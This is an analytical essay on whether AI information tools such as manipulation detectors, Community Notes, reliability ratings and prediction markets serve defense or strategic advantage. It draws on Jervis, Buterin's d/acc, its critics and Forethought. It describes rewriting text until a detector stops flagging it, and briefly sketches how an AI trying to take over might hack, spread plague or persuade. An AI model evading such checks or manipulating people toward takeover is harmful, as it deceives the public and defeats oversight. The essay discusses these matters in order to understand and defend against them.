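# Defensive and Strategic Uses of AI Information Tools

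## What counts as a defensive or a strategic use

AI information tools are programs that help people judge what they read, see and hear. Most belong to one of five families. Crowd annotation lets a platform's users write short context notes on posts and rate one another's notes, as on X's Community Notes, the model for what *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) calls "crowdsourced context systems". Detectors are models that score content or accounts for signs of manipulation or machine generation. Provenance tools keep or reconstruct the record of where content or a claim came from and how it changed. Reliability ratings compare a speaker's past claims, predictions and promises with what turned out to be true. Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a running public estimate of how likely the event is. Crowd notes and markets can run without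 AI, but AI systems can also write the notes and make the forecasts.

AI information tools are often protective, as people usually describe them, but they can also help misleading messages escape detection. Suppose a political campaign buys a manipulation detector, a model that marks loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim. The staff run it on the ads and texts that the other side sends to the campaign's supporters, and they warn supporters about whatever it flags. They also run it on their own drafts. When it marks two sentences in a fundraising email, a staffer rewrites them and reruns the email until no marks are left. The final email may be more honest, or it may be just as misleading in wording that the detector doesn't catch.

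The campaign is invented, but the product is close to one that researchers have proposed. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a "rhetoric layer" that underlines misleading passages for readers. It also describes a "write mode" that checks a draft the way a programmer's software checks code for mistakes, to help authors who might mislead by accident. An author who wants to mislead without getting caught could use the same software unchanged.

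A defensive use of a tool aims to protect one's own beliefs, or the public's, from distortion, as the morning's work does. A strategic use aims to gain an edge over a rival by shaping others' beliefs, silencing them or knowing what they do not. The afternoon's work is strategic if the staff are looking for wording that avoids the flag. Calling a use strategic does not imply that it is wrong, since a campaign that wins the argument by studying its rival's record more carefully has also gained an edge. One act can be both defensive and strategic. The morning scan protects supporters and also helps the campaign keep their votes. If the staff never show supporters the marks on the campaign's own messages, the protection is real but one-sided, which benefits the campaign.

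### Design, purpose and effect

A tool can be defensive in its design, in its user's purpose, or in its effect once many actors have it, and these senses are easy to confuse. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) combines all three. It defines defensive AI applications as systems "designed or utilized to protect, detect, and respond to threats", and adds that such applications make societies safer. Combining the senses does little harm for one of the paper's examples, fraud detection at a bank, because there the design, purpose and effect are normally all defensive.

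The campaign used a tool designed for protection to serve a strategic purpose. The reverse also happens. A health agency might use ad-testing software, built to sell things, to find out which explanation of a vaccine rumor parents understand.

The purpose of a use can also differ from its effect. Forethought suggests selling reliability assessments of companies' statements to finance firms that would trade on them. A trader who buys such an assessment wants to know something that other traders don't, which is a clear strategic use. But if most large traders came to hold similar assessments, the market would discount forecasts from an executive with a record of inflating them, and the executive would have less reason to inflate the next one. The public would be better informed, though no one involved had intended that.

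Tools built for defense can also help attackers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), building AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may speed up attack as well, since tools that find vulnerabilities in software so that its owners can fix them may also show intruders where to break in. Sometimes a tool's effect may depend only on who has it, even when its design and purpose are the same. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) calls automated forecasting, scenario planning and analysis of public records "double-edged swords" that are most likely to do good if many people have them. The worry is that if these tools keep improving with the money spent on computation, the richest users will outmaneuver everyone else.

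Design is easier for an outsider to examine than purpose, which is mostly in the user's head, or effect, which appears late and is hard to separate from everything else that was going on. This probably explains why so much of the argument about protective tools is about design, and it is a reason to be suspicious of how quickly that argument settles. Corsi and colleagues hold that, with some exceptions, neither offense nor defense is intrinsic to AI technology. The same pattern recognition can spot an anomaly in a network or help an attack avoid looking like one. Design can still matter, because a tool that both sides can use may be much more useful to one of them.

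### Jervis's two questions

Scholars of war faced this problem first. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open also threatened every country that had a coast to raid or trade to cut off. Jervis found that the severity of this dilemma depends largely on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether anyone can tell them apart.

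He said offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. He then split this into cost and timing. Cost concerns whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. Suppose fifty cents is enough. If one state adds $100 million in arms, its neighbor can restore its own safety with $50 million, the first state can answer that with $25 million, and total spending levels off at about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar of attack instead takes $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep rising. Timing concerns whether a state does better with its existing forces by striking first or by waiting. In 1914 both sides believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilization. Trenches and machine guns soon proved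 them wrong, but the belief was enough to hurry them into war.

Later writers have stretched the term "offense-defense balance." *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists uses that refer to stability, the extent of damage, coercion and difficulty. For information tools, the most workable sense is close to Jervis's question about how much it costs to attack compared with defending against the attack. Corsi and colleagues think that attackers using AI often have an initial advantage. Someone who makes a deepfake needs fairly accessible tools and one audience that will believe it, while the defenders need to coordinate, integrate their protection across platforms and keep adapting.

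That is only a tendency, because the price of defense depends partly on how people organize it, including whether many readers share the same check. In late 2025, Forethought roughly estimated that a good AI-written context note on a short post would cost between one and ten cents, which is almost nothing per reader if thousands of people read it. Running a rhetoric checker over everything one person reads in an hour might take three million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies bill for), which would have cost at least a dollar and possibly a hundred times more.

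Jervis began his discussion of whether observers can tell offense from defense with the skeptics. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis pointed out that both criminals and police can wear bulletproof vests. Anti-aircraft missiles can only be used against planes that come within their range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advance. The campaign's use of its detector in the afternoon is similar.

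But Jervis kept the distinction. He sided with the British foreign secretary John Simon, who argued that some cases are clearly on one side or the other even if no fine line separates them. The useful test is whether a weapon helps more in attack or in defense. Forts help more in defense because they cannot advance with an army. When Russia chose a wider railroad gauge than its neighbors, it made an invasion of its territory harder to supply and threatened no one. Where offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, peaceful states can recognize one another, get early warning when a state starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons.

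Combining the answers gives four situations. The worst is when attack has the advantage and an attacker's equipment looks the same as a defender's. States that only want to keep what they have must then buy what aggressors buy, and they end up acting like aggressors too, because attacking is the best protection. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, at least as its leaders understood the technology.

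If defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive equipment look alike, the dilemma remains in a weaker form. When one state makes itself safer, its neighbors lose less safety than it gains, so they can react slowly, and the amount of arms a state buys is some evidence of what it wants. On his account, most of history resembled this.

Where attack has the advantage but offensive and defensive equipment can be told apart, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening others. It is still not safe, because aggression can pay, states have to watch one another, and a large enough advantage may lead even a peaceful state to attack first. The situation is doubly safe when defense has the advantage and defensive equipment is recognizable. Peaceful states then have no reason to buy offensive weapons, so any state that buys them reveals its aggressive intentions.

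Under Jervis's scheme, the manipulation detector is a tool whose offensive and defensive uses look the same. An outsider who learns that a campaign has bought one learns almost nothing about how the campaign will use it. Whether attack or defense gains more from the detector depends on whether rewriting a message is easier than catching the rewrite, which is an empirical question about how people can use detectors to evade detection. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that favor defense and spread power, requires sorting tools in roughly Jervis's way, and information tools are among those it tries to sort.

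### Where information differs from weapons

Jervis could say that the essence of defense is keeping the other side out of your territory, but speech has no such boundary. Every attempt to persuade enters someone else's mind, even when that person is later glad of it. A voter who accepts only what she already believes would count as well defended under the territorial test, even though she would be badly informed.

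People can sincerely disagree about who is attacking. A nineteenth-century case in Jervis fits modern arguments over speech better than his examples about tanks do. The Austrian statesman Metternich reasoned that a small state's mistakes in its internal affairs could disturb its neighbors, that this disturbance amounted to interference in their affairs, and that a great power therefore had a duty to supervise the small state's politics. Austria saw this as self-protection. Britain, surrounded by sea and with little fear that foreign revolutions would spread, rejected the doctrine. A context note under a politician's post can cause a similar disagreement. Readers who trust the note see a defense against a misleading claim, while the politician sees an attack on an honest one. Forethought expects unreliable sources to have strong reasons to denounce reliability ratings as unreliable, and perhaps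 to set up rival ratings. Two rating sites that call each other propaganda look much the same from outside. Forethought proposes letting anyone audit how a rating was made, which helps those who take the trouble to look.

The other difference is that defenders are protecting beliefs, and must act on them by much the same means as attackers. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025) models the contest as two opposing teams that act on the same citizens through the same social media, with the defenders following a process similar to the attackers'. Unlike territory, which is worth holding whatever is on it, a belief is worth defending only if it is true, or at least if its holder would endorse the way she came to it if she saw it. A government that shields its citizens' existing opinions may be shielding a mistake, so Jervis's peaceful state, which only wants to keep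 what it has, has no exact counterpart here.

One way to judge whether an information tool is defensive is to ask whether it works better for people who are right. Scott Alexander's blog post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for anyone. Documentaries are symmetric, for example, because health officials can make a moving one about a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whom tobacco-funded research saved. Alexander claimed that careful argument between people who want to find out the answer is asymmetric, because the side with the truth has better evidence to show. He admitted that it is slow and works only on people who are willing to take part. Asymmetry of this kind is a better sign of defensive design than a protective label, because it doesn't require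 anyone to agree beforehand on who the attacker is.

Alexander later found a flaw in this test. His Slate Star Codex post *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* argues that the asymmetry can favor the wrong side when the good arguments for a position are harder to follow than the bad arguments against it. His example was higher pay for members of Congress. He thought the case for it was overwhelming, but it takes a paragraph to explain, while an opponent can reply "elitist shill" in two words. In such cases, more debate can move the public further from the right answer unless the people debating also give it more time and care. A tool that gives each side one or two sentences has the same weakness, because it favors truths that can be stated that briefly.

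## How defensive accelerationism classifies information defense

Vitalik Buterin set out defensive accelerationism in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay about which technologies are worth speeding up. At the time, "effective accelerationists" (e/acc) were arguing for faster progress in almost every area. Buterin shared much of their enthusiasm but thought direction mattered as well as speed, so he sorted technologies by whether they make attack or defense easier. He defined attacking people very broadly, as doing things that go against their interests and that they feel the need to react to, a definition that covers lies as well as missiles.

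Buterin prefers a world where defense is easy partly because fewer people die in it and partly because he thinks it is freer. He gives Switzerland's mountains some of the credit for its powerful cantons and its referendums on major questions. Steep terrain also helped the stateless peoples of Zomia, in the highlands of Southeast Asia, keep their independence. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he argued that where attack is easy, either people live with a constant risk of catastrophe or someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge for good.

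Under d/acc, builders should make tools that are "naturally more effective" for building and protecting than for destruction, so that safety does not depend on good people, or good AIs, being in charge. The tools should also work without giving more power to a central authority. As one example of such an authority failing, Buterin says the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If platforms had let one such body label false health claims, they might have labeled that true claim false for years.

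Buterin had also seen how badly groups handle punishment. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a program that matches small donations to projects from a common pool. In one round, some of the biggest winners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. He proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central judge find it much harder to respond to bad behavior than to good, and that this is why even democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a small board. Defensive tools reduce the number of such decisions. He argued that people with good tools for telling truth from misinformation have less need to fight over censorship.

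### Four domains, and who the attacker is

Buterin separates the world of atoms from the world of bits, and divides atoms by scale. On the large scale, he thinks the most underrated defense is infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the Starlink satellite internet that helped keep Ukraine connected. The small scale covers defenses against disease, including air filtering, testing wastewater for pathogens, and vaccines whose designs anyone can inspect. These fit d/acc well because they protect people without being much use for attack. A clean-air system in a school, for example, protects the people inside and is almost useless for making anyone else ill.

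Buterin classifies digital defenses by asking "how hard is it to agree, in principle, who the attacker is?" When someone breaks into a crypto wallet or floods a website with traffic until it goes down, reasonable people agree who is at fault, and he calls protection against such acts cyber defense. His examples include secure chips inside phones and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a person show that she holds a valid passport from some country without revealing which citizen she is. Where people have more trouble agreeing who is at fault, he calls the protection "info-defense".

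Buterin's main examples of information defense are Community Notes and prediction markets. He likes Community Notes because it favors notes that users across the political spectrum approve over notes that are merely popular. Scams are an intermediate case because people agree about what counts as a scam more than they agree about a political controversy, but less than they agree about a break-in. MetaMask, a crypto wallet, already blocks sites that appear in a database of known scams. Buterin wants wallets to go further and help users understand what they are signing, with this help included in wallets or browsers by default.

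Buterin considers information defense inherently more collective than cyber defense. Good cryptography can protect one person's wallet whatever her neighbors think, but to find out whether an investment is a Ponzi scheme, she needs to draw on the judgment of a large and sophisticated group. He suggests building something like Community Notes into browsers so that it covers the whole web.

Buterin sorts the digital domains by how much people agree about who the attacker is, which is separate from whether a tool helps defenders more than attackers. Everyone agrees that someone who breaks into a bank's network is the attacker, yet vulnerability-finding software can help that person too. A tool can also be asymmetric in Alexander's sense, working better for honest speakers, even when people disagree about who is misleading whom. Classifying a tool as information defense therefore identifies only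 the kind of harm it addresses. Whether the tool is naturally better at protecting needs a separate argument, and for information tools Buterin mostly offers examples. The blurb for his conference talk *The d/acc Vision* (2024) lists "public epistemics", roughly how the public comes to know things, among the defensive technologies, a term that does not specify who is attacking.

### Surviving and thriving

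Some of the social technologies Buterin favors help well-meaning people reach agreement, whereas defense protects them from badly intentioned people or from nature. In a passage of the 2023 essay on social technology "beyond the 'defense' framing", he admitted that critics could fairly accuse him of shoehorning these tools into the category of defense. He called promoting them "democracy acceleration".

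Buterin's main example is pol.is, which is older than Community Notes and uses a similar algorithm. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software identifies statements that otherwise opposed groups both support. In 2016 and 2017, Ethereum's community used a cruder tool, Carbonvote, to measure opinion on disputed changes. It weighted votes by how much of the currency each voter held, so a few rich holders dominated the outcome. Buterin thinks a better version could combine several signs of membership in the community, such as attending events or working on the protocol.

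In his 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin classified information defense tools by adding an axis from "survive" to "thrive" to his chart. Community Notes is for highly adversarial environments, pol.is is for reasonably cooperative ones, and prediction markets are valuable in both. He argued that the two ends of the axis have much in common in every domain. For example, batteries and solar panels make a country richer and also harder to cut off, and research on viruses that linger in the body may help with both Long Covid and aging.

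For information tools, the axis describes the setting at least as much as the tool. A town might use pol.is to discuss a bus route, with everyone voting honestly, and then use the same software for a zoning dispute in which a developer recruits people to vote for statements that make his plan look like common ground. The axis is therefore useful as a warning that a tool's success among cooperative people is weak evidence about what it will do once someone has a reason to cheat.

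### Prediction markets as a test case

Prediction markets are a good test because Buterin places them at both ends of the axis. If a winning contract pays a dollar, a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. The 2025 essay has a scene set in 2042 in which a city resident sees reports of a possible pandemic. Most such reports come to nothing, but this time the markets show a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases, so she takes more care. A low price is also useful to her, because it lets her ignore the headlines. Buterin had seen something similar in 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He thought a contract on Polymarket, a large prediction market, usefully summarized what each hour's revelations meant.

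People can also make money by countering exaggerated fear or hype. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Profits $70,000 on Polymarket*, Buterin earned about 16 percent on $440,000 by looking for markets in a state of "madness" and betting against events whose prices were inflated, such as a collapse of the dollar. Each bet pushed the price toward a calmer estimate. His purpose was strategic, since he wanted to profit from other traders' mistakes, but the bets also had a defensive effect for anyone who later relied on the price.

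Buterin's profit is also evidence against trusting these prices too much. If he could find contracts that were badly overpriced, people who looked at them before he traded were getting a false alarm. One person's winnings are too little evidence to judge how common this is, and part of them may be luck. But a market corrects a panic only when someone with money and patience thinks it is worth the trouble to trade against it.

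Inside knowledge is a harder case. In January 2026 a Polymarket account that had bet roughly $30,000 on Nicolás Maduro losing power in Venezuela made more than $400,000 when American forces captured him, and many people suspected the trader had known about the raid. A trade like that takes money from people who lack the information. It also makes the price more accurate, which is what the public wants from it. But a contract on a secret military operation can alert the operation's target, so a more accurate price might get soldiers killed.

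Some traders can decide the outcome they are betting on. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading a list of words because people had been betting on which words the company would use. The stakes were small and he treated it as a joke. Any market on what one person will say or do gives that person the same opportunity, and the price may reflect that person's own bets.

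The cost of manipulating a prediction market's price depends on how much well-informed traders bet against the manipulator. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and someone wants depositors to think the chance is 40 percent. He buys contracts that pay $1 if the bank fails until the price reaches 40 cents, and expects to lose about 30 cents on each one he buys at that price. If well-informed traders sell him 100,000 contracts there, he expects to lose about $30,000. If hardly anyone is watching and he needs only 1,000, he expects to lose about $300. Buterin acknowledged in 2023 that most prediction markets have low volume, except those on the most high-profile events. Manipulation is therefore cheapest on obscure questions, where readers also have the fewest other sources to check a price against. Buterin proposed adding AI traders to these markets, which could make manipulation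 much more expensive as long as the AIs don't all make the same mistake.

So prediction markets meet the d/acc condition only in part. They favor protection when many informed people can trade, when no trader controls the outcome, and when the information is safe for everyone to have. By 2026 Buterin himself was unhappy with them. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* describes a plan in which people would hold personalized bundles of prediction market shares to keep their finances stable, much as they now hold dollars. That would be a kind of insurance, and it could make prices a little less useful as estimates, because someone who fears a rise in rents may pay 25 cents for a contract that she thinks has a 20 percent chance of paying out.

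### Differential technology development

In the 2023 essay, Buterin told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, that d/acc is "a re-branding" of their idea of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The standard account of that idea, *Differential Technology Development* (2022) by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, argues that governments and funders can reduce risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that raise risk and advancing those that lower it.

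Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Defensive technologies protect people from the harms of another technology, safety technologies make the risky technology less harmful, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For example, a program that detects cloned voices is a defensive technology. A voice generator that won't copy a living person's voice without permission is a safety technology, and a substitute might be a synthetic voice that resembles no one. Buterin's information defense mostly concerns tools like the detector, so it is easy to overlook changes to the generators.

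The two ideas also differ on who may hold the tools. If a government ran an excellent detector of cloned voices but kept its workings secret, this might well count as progress under the 2022 account, particularly if the detector were ready before cloning became common. Buterin would object that citizens would have to take the government's word for which recordings are real. d/acc is therefore stricter about who holds power. Its 2023 version was less strict about delaying dangerous technology, because the only specific restraint Buterin called for then was not building risky forms of superintelligence.

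Whether an information tool favors defense depends partly on timing, which the phrase "naturally more effective" can obscure. A program that flags misleading rhetoric will catch more in its first month than after writers have spent a year running their drafts through it. Buterin accepts that a technology may play different roles over different time horizons. If a tool's targets can study it, its balance of offense and defense may change within months.

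### Objections and replies

Buterin expected people to complain that his categories are fuzzy. He replied that "freedom" is also fuzzy, since people argue over whether taxes reduce it, and that ambiguity at the edges is a reason to understand a principle better, not to drop it. This is a fair answer for most of the scheme, where the hard cases are exceptions. It is less convincing for information defense, which Buterin defines by disagreement about who the attacker is.

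The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) developed this point two days after the essay appeared, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. He observed that many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive. Asking whether a technology lets one group kill another or saves lives doesn't settle the matter either, because a group can kill by withholding a vaccine, and that doesn't make vaccines offensive. Nielsen found it clearer to ask whose interest a use serves. He noted that even this is difficult with misinformation, because people who spread it often believe they are helping their listeners, and some of what is now considered misinformation will become conventional wisdom.

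Community Notes offers d/acc a way around the problem of agreeing on who is attacking whom, because its users only have to agree that a particular note is helpful. People can do that even if they think badly of one another's politics. But the method produces no answer on claims where the camps stay divided about the facts, and those may be the claims readers most want help with.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said there would be time to build good defenses if strong AI were fifty years away, but artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might be three years away, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, they argued, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down bad ones. In the 2025 essay, Buterin accepted that he had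 offered no specific plan for this.

He then proposed two measures. The first was legal liability for harm, mainly for people who use AI but also for those who deploy and develop it, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. He thought liability could also push people to adopt defenses, and cited Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as an example from the information domain. The second, in case liability was too weak, was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies each week to keep running, and the signatures would work for every device or for none, so that no government could exempt its own military.

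Vitalik Buterin described legal liability and a mechanism for pausing AI hardware as stopgaps to buy time for d/acc technologies, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. He assigned a defense to each, with information defense countering persuasion. His reply accepts much of his critics' case that time is short. However, the pause mechanism would give a lot of power to three bodies with a veto over the world's AI chips, even if its all-or-nothing design limits what they could do with it. Time also matters for information tools because, although Community Notes and prediction markets already exist, people may need years of experience to learn when to rely on them.

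A related objection is that some technologies may do damage that can't be repaired. Buterin wrote in 2023 that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, if people make the effort, as with smog and the ozone layer. Those problems left people alive to work on them for decades. Nielsen worried about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. If such recipes exist, he thought, the only sensible way to govern them is to remain ignorant of them, and d/acc has no method for that. This would also limit information defense, because tools that help everyone find and check true claims would also help people find and check these recipes.

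In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that attack can have the advantage in one domain without disaster, because defense in other domains can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, yet it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole now favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. But castles and cannons are both part of physical warfare, while a secure computer does nothing to stop a biological virus. Information defense can help somewhat in other domains, since people who can tell good health advice from bad are easier to protect in an epidemic, but it can't replace a vaccine.

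Funding is another difficulty. Nielsen pointed out that safety is often a public good, meaning it benefits many people who don't pay for it, and that markets tend to undersupply such goods. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Information tools have the same problem. A company that tests advertisements can charge the advertiser, but a tool that makes a whole electorate slightly harder to fool has no obvious customer.

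In 2025, Buterin proposed improving the funding of public goods and described a mechanism called deep funding. Jurors get a small random sample of narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to outcome C, and by how much. Anyone may submit an AI model to answer all such questions. The system then combines the models using the weights that best match the jurors' answers and divides the money accordingly. This would let a few careful human judgments guide many payments. Deep funding could help pay for a protective tool, but it does not determine who uses the tool afterward or for what.

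Nielsen was also pessimistic about keeping power spread out. He thinks technology centralizes control in the hands of the people who make it, and that open source software changes this less than its supporters hope. People can modify their browsers in principle, but in practice they are stuck with what they are given. He was cautious about Buterin's evidence that the public distrusts central control. In all nine Twitter polls, a majority preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting a single group monopolize it. Nielsen noted that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so the result is about what one would expect.

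The point about toolmakers applies to Community Notes, the best-known example of information defense. Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes* quotes Buterin as saying that the system may be the closest thing to "crypto values" in the mainstream world, although it is not a crypto project. He was referring to its requirement that contributors agree. But one company owns the platform, and contributors have no say over whether it keeps the system.

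Some later critics want to work on the categories from within d/acc. The d/acc research group's *Introduction* presents a project called "critical d/acc", which aims to take apart d/acc's component ideas in public, on the theory that this will strengthen its ethical intuitions. So far the project is more a statement of intent than a rival classification.

### Buterin's restatements in 2026

In February 2026 Buterin published a new account of how AI and crypto should fit together, which 林田 summarized in *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表*. He rejected the belief that whoever develops AI first wins, and repeated that direction matters more than speed. He also wanted AI to extend human judgment in prediction markets and the governance of online organizations. Blockworks' *Thursday links* describes another restatement of his views, in which he urged the Ethereum community to pursue "detotalization",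 meaning technology that lets people opt out of centralized control. His short list of liberating technologies included Community Notes, Starlink and the messaging app Signal, but not Ethereum.

Buterin seems to have become more skeptical of slowing AI down. In November 2026, *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reported that he considers attempts to do so hopeless and fears that AI safety will end in the dominance of a few unless someone builds an alternative. In 2025 he still held a temporary cut in computing power in reserve. If he has given that up, his answer to critics with short timelines depends much more on the defensive technologies themselves.

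The February account also treated information defense differently. In 2023 Buterin had stressed that people need a large group to help them recognize a scam. Now he described users running language models on their own machines to check contracts and transactions without relying on anyone else's interface. This fits his distrust of central authorities, and no company can withdraw the protection. But a private check that finds a fraudulent contract protects only the person who ran it, unless they tell others, while an entry in a shared scam database can protect other users too.

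## Why shared tools deter lying and private ones give an edge

Someone who checks a contract privately can protect herself from fraud, but she hardly discourages the fraudster, who needs only a few other people not to check. In a December 2025 article, Forethought expected AI information tools to have most of their impact by deterring dishonesty and changing what people say in public, more than by helping individuals judge what they hear. Speakers have less reason to lie if they know the lie will make them look bad.

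Forethought describes two equilibria, patterns that tend to sustain themselves once a society settles into them. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most of what people say publicly under their own names is honest. Others disapprove of exceptions and often find it worthwhile to investigate suspicious claims, so people usually do best by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people lie a lot and face little punishment, so lying is often to their advantage, and most people have trouble knowing whom to trust. Forethought compares this to corruption, where an official who takes bribes runs little risk if everyone else in the office takes them too.

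Making claims easier to check could move a society toward honesty by changing the consequences of lying. Forethought thinks societies are most open to such a change when a new technology alters how people communicate, especially if it alters how hard it is to monitor honesty. It claims only that its tools could "at least conceivably" help.

### When a lie pays

The model and numbers here illustrate the argument and are not Forethought's own. Suppose a candidate gains g from a false claim if nobody exposes it and loses L if somebody does, and the chance of exposure is p. The expected gain from lying is (1 − p)g − pL, which is positive only when p is below g/(g + L). If g is 10 and L is 30, lying benefits the candidate on average only when the chance of exposure is below 0.25.

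When checking is slow and expensive, p might be 0.1. The lie is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so a candidate who cares only about winning tells it. If voters and journalists get a cheap checker that raises p to 0.4 for every candidate, the same lie is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. She stops lying, even though the checker still misses six lies in ten.

Now suppose one campaign owns the checker, runs it only on its rival's speeches and publishes what it finds.

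| Who faces the better checker | Value of a lie to the owner | Value of a lie to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +6 | +6 |
| Both candidates | −6 | −6 |
| Only the rival | +6 | −6 |

Voters gain something in the last case because they hear lies from one candidate instead of two. But the owner can now benefit from lying, while the rival can't. The owner's lies may also become more valuable if hearing the truth from the rival makes voters more trusting. If g rises to 15 for the owner, the threshold rises to a third. If the owner keeps the findings secret, nobody's risk of exposure changes, but the owner knows where the rival is weak and can choose when to use that knowledge.

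In December 2025, Forethought promised to return to the risks of these technologies. Its paper *The good, the bad and the ugly* comes closest to doing so, though Forethought doesn't describe it as the promised follow-up. In it, Forethought shares the worry that the richest users of AI will outmaneuver everyone else. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, companies and nations with a lot of computing power can easily distract the public from inconvenient facts, but their own AI systems learn from the same polluted public information, so their understanding gets worse too. Alternatively, they might keep a clear picture for themselves and leave everyone else with a distorted one indefinitely. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely. The first possibility would limit what anyone gains from a private tool, but only after a lot of damage to everyone else.

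### Why a society can stay stuck

The model so far treats L, the loss from being exposed, as fixed, but it depends on what other people do. Suppose L is 30 in a society where everyone else is honest and 5 where everyone else lies, because one more liar is unremarkable there. The threshold is then 0.25 in the honest society and 10/15, or about 0.67, in the dishonest one. A checker that catches 40 percent of lies would therefore deter lying in the first society but not in the second.

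If L falls steadily from 30 to 5 as the share of liars rises, lying pays at p = 0.4 whenever more than 60 percent of speakers lie. A society of liars could escape by getting a checker that catches more than two-thirds of lies. A checker that catches 40 percent would also be enough if something else, such as an agreement among newspapers to stop quoting people they have caught lying, first brought the share of liars below 60 percent. This is a reason to introduce checking before honesty collapses, because at p = 0.1 lying pays even when L is 30.

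Forethought thinks AI could improve or degrade public reasoning further than before. In the past, propagandists needed willing accomplices, and the more they distorted things, the more opposition they provoked. Improving public reasoning also took effort, and people tended to let up when things were going well. AI systems could do the work of distorting or improving public reasoning, faster than people and institutions adapt.

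False alarms weaken deterrence. If the checker wrongly flags an honest claim with probability f, honest speakers lose fL on average, and the detection rate needed to deter lying rises to (g + fL)/(g + L). With f at 0.2, g at 10 and L at 30, that is 16/40, or 0.4. A checker that catches 40 percent of lies but also flags one honest claim in five therefore leaves speakers no better off being honest than lying. Catching more lies doesn't help if it also causes too many more false alarms.

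### How reliability tracking would work

Of the tools on Forethought's list, reliability tracking, the software that would produce reliability ratings, fits this model most directly because it could raise both p and L. People are more likely to notice a false statement if software checks it, and the statement continues to hurt the speaker if it lowers a rating that readers see next to everything he says later. Forethought thinks this feedback is missing today. Pundits whose bold predictions fail make new ones, politicians expect voters to forget impossible promises, and some chief executives expect excitement about a product to fade before anyone holds them to their claims about it.

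The software would compile a database of someone's public statements. It would take a sample of specific claims, record when the person made each one, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare factual claims with primary sources and predictions with what happened, and check whether the person kept each promise on time. The software would then combine the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim. A reader might learn, for example, that a transport minister is accurate about accident figures but that new railway lines usually open years after the date the minister promised. Readers would see the ratings in a browser, with a warning for unreliable speakers, and could look up how the software scored each claim or change the method.

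Forethought estimates that judging one claim might take thousands of tokens and that a useful record might need anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, for a total of a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person assessed. A $200 assessment shared by 10,000 readers costs two cents each. Assessing fifty officials at that price would cost a single voter $10,000, which very few would spend, but a campaign could easily afford $200 to assess one opponent. So at the more thorough end, organizations can afford their own assessments, while ordinary people have to rely on someone else's ratings.

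Several design problems could weaken the ratings as a deterrent. Many claims are vague, and Forethought's best guess is to score them with a weighted average over their plausible interpretations. A skilled evader could then get a middling score for a statement that misleads nearly everyone who hears it. Speakers could also protect their ratings by saying only boring things or by deleting statements that have aged badly, so Forethought would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

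For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the claims as controversial. Choosing sources might make people more willing to use the tool, but it weakens deterrence. If a politician misstates crime figures, the tool would show a bad rating mainly to readers who trust the agency that published the official figures. Supporters who trust a different source would see a good rating, so he would lose only the approval of people who probably weren't going to vote for him.

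### How an owner could tilt the ratings

An owner who wanted an edge could tilt the ratings without falsifying anything, perhaps most easily through the choice of sources. Governments, unions and employers often publish different figures for the same thing, such as unemployment, and the owner could score each side against whichever figures suit the owner. An outsider can catch this if the tool shows the source for each score.

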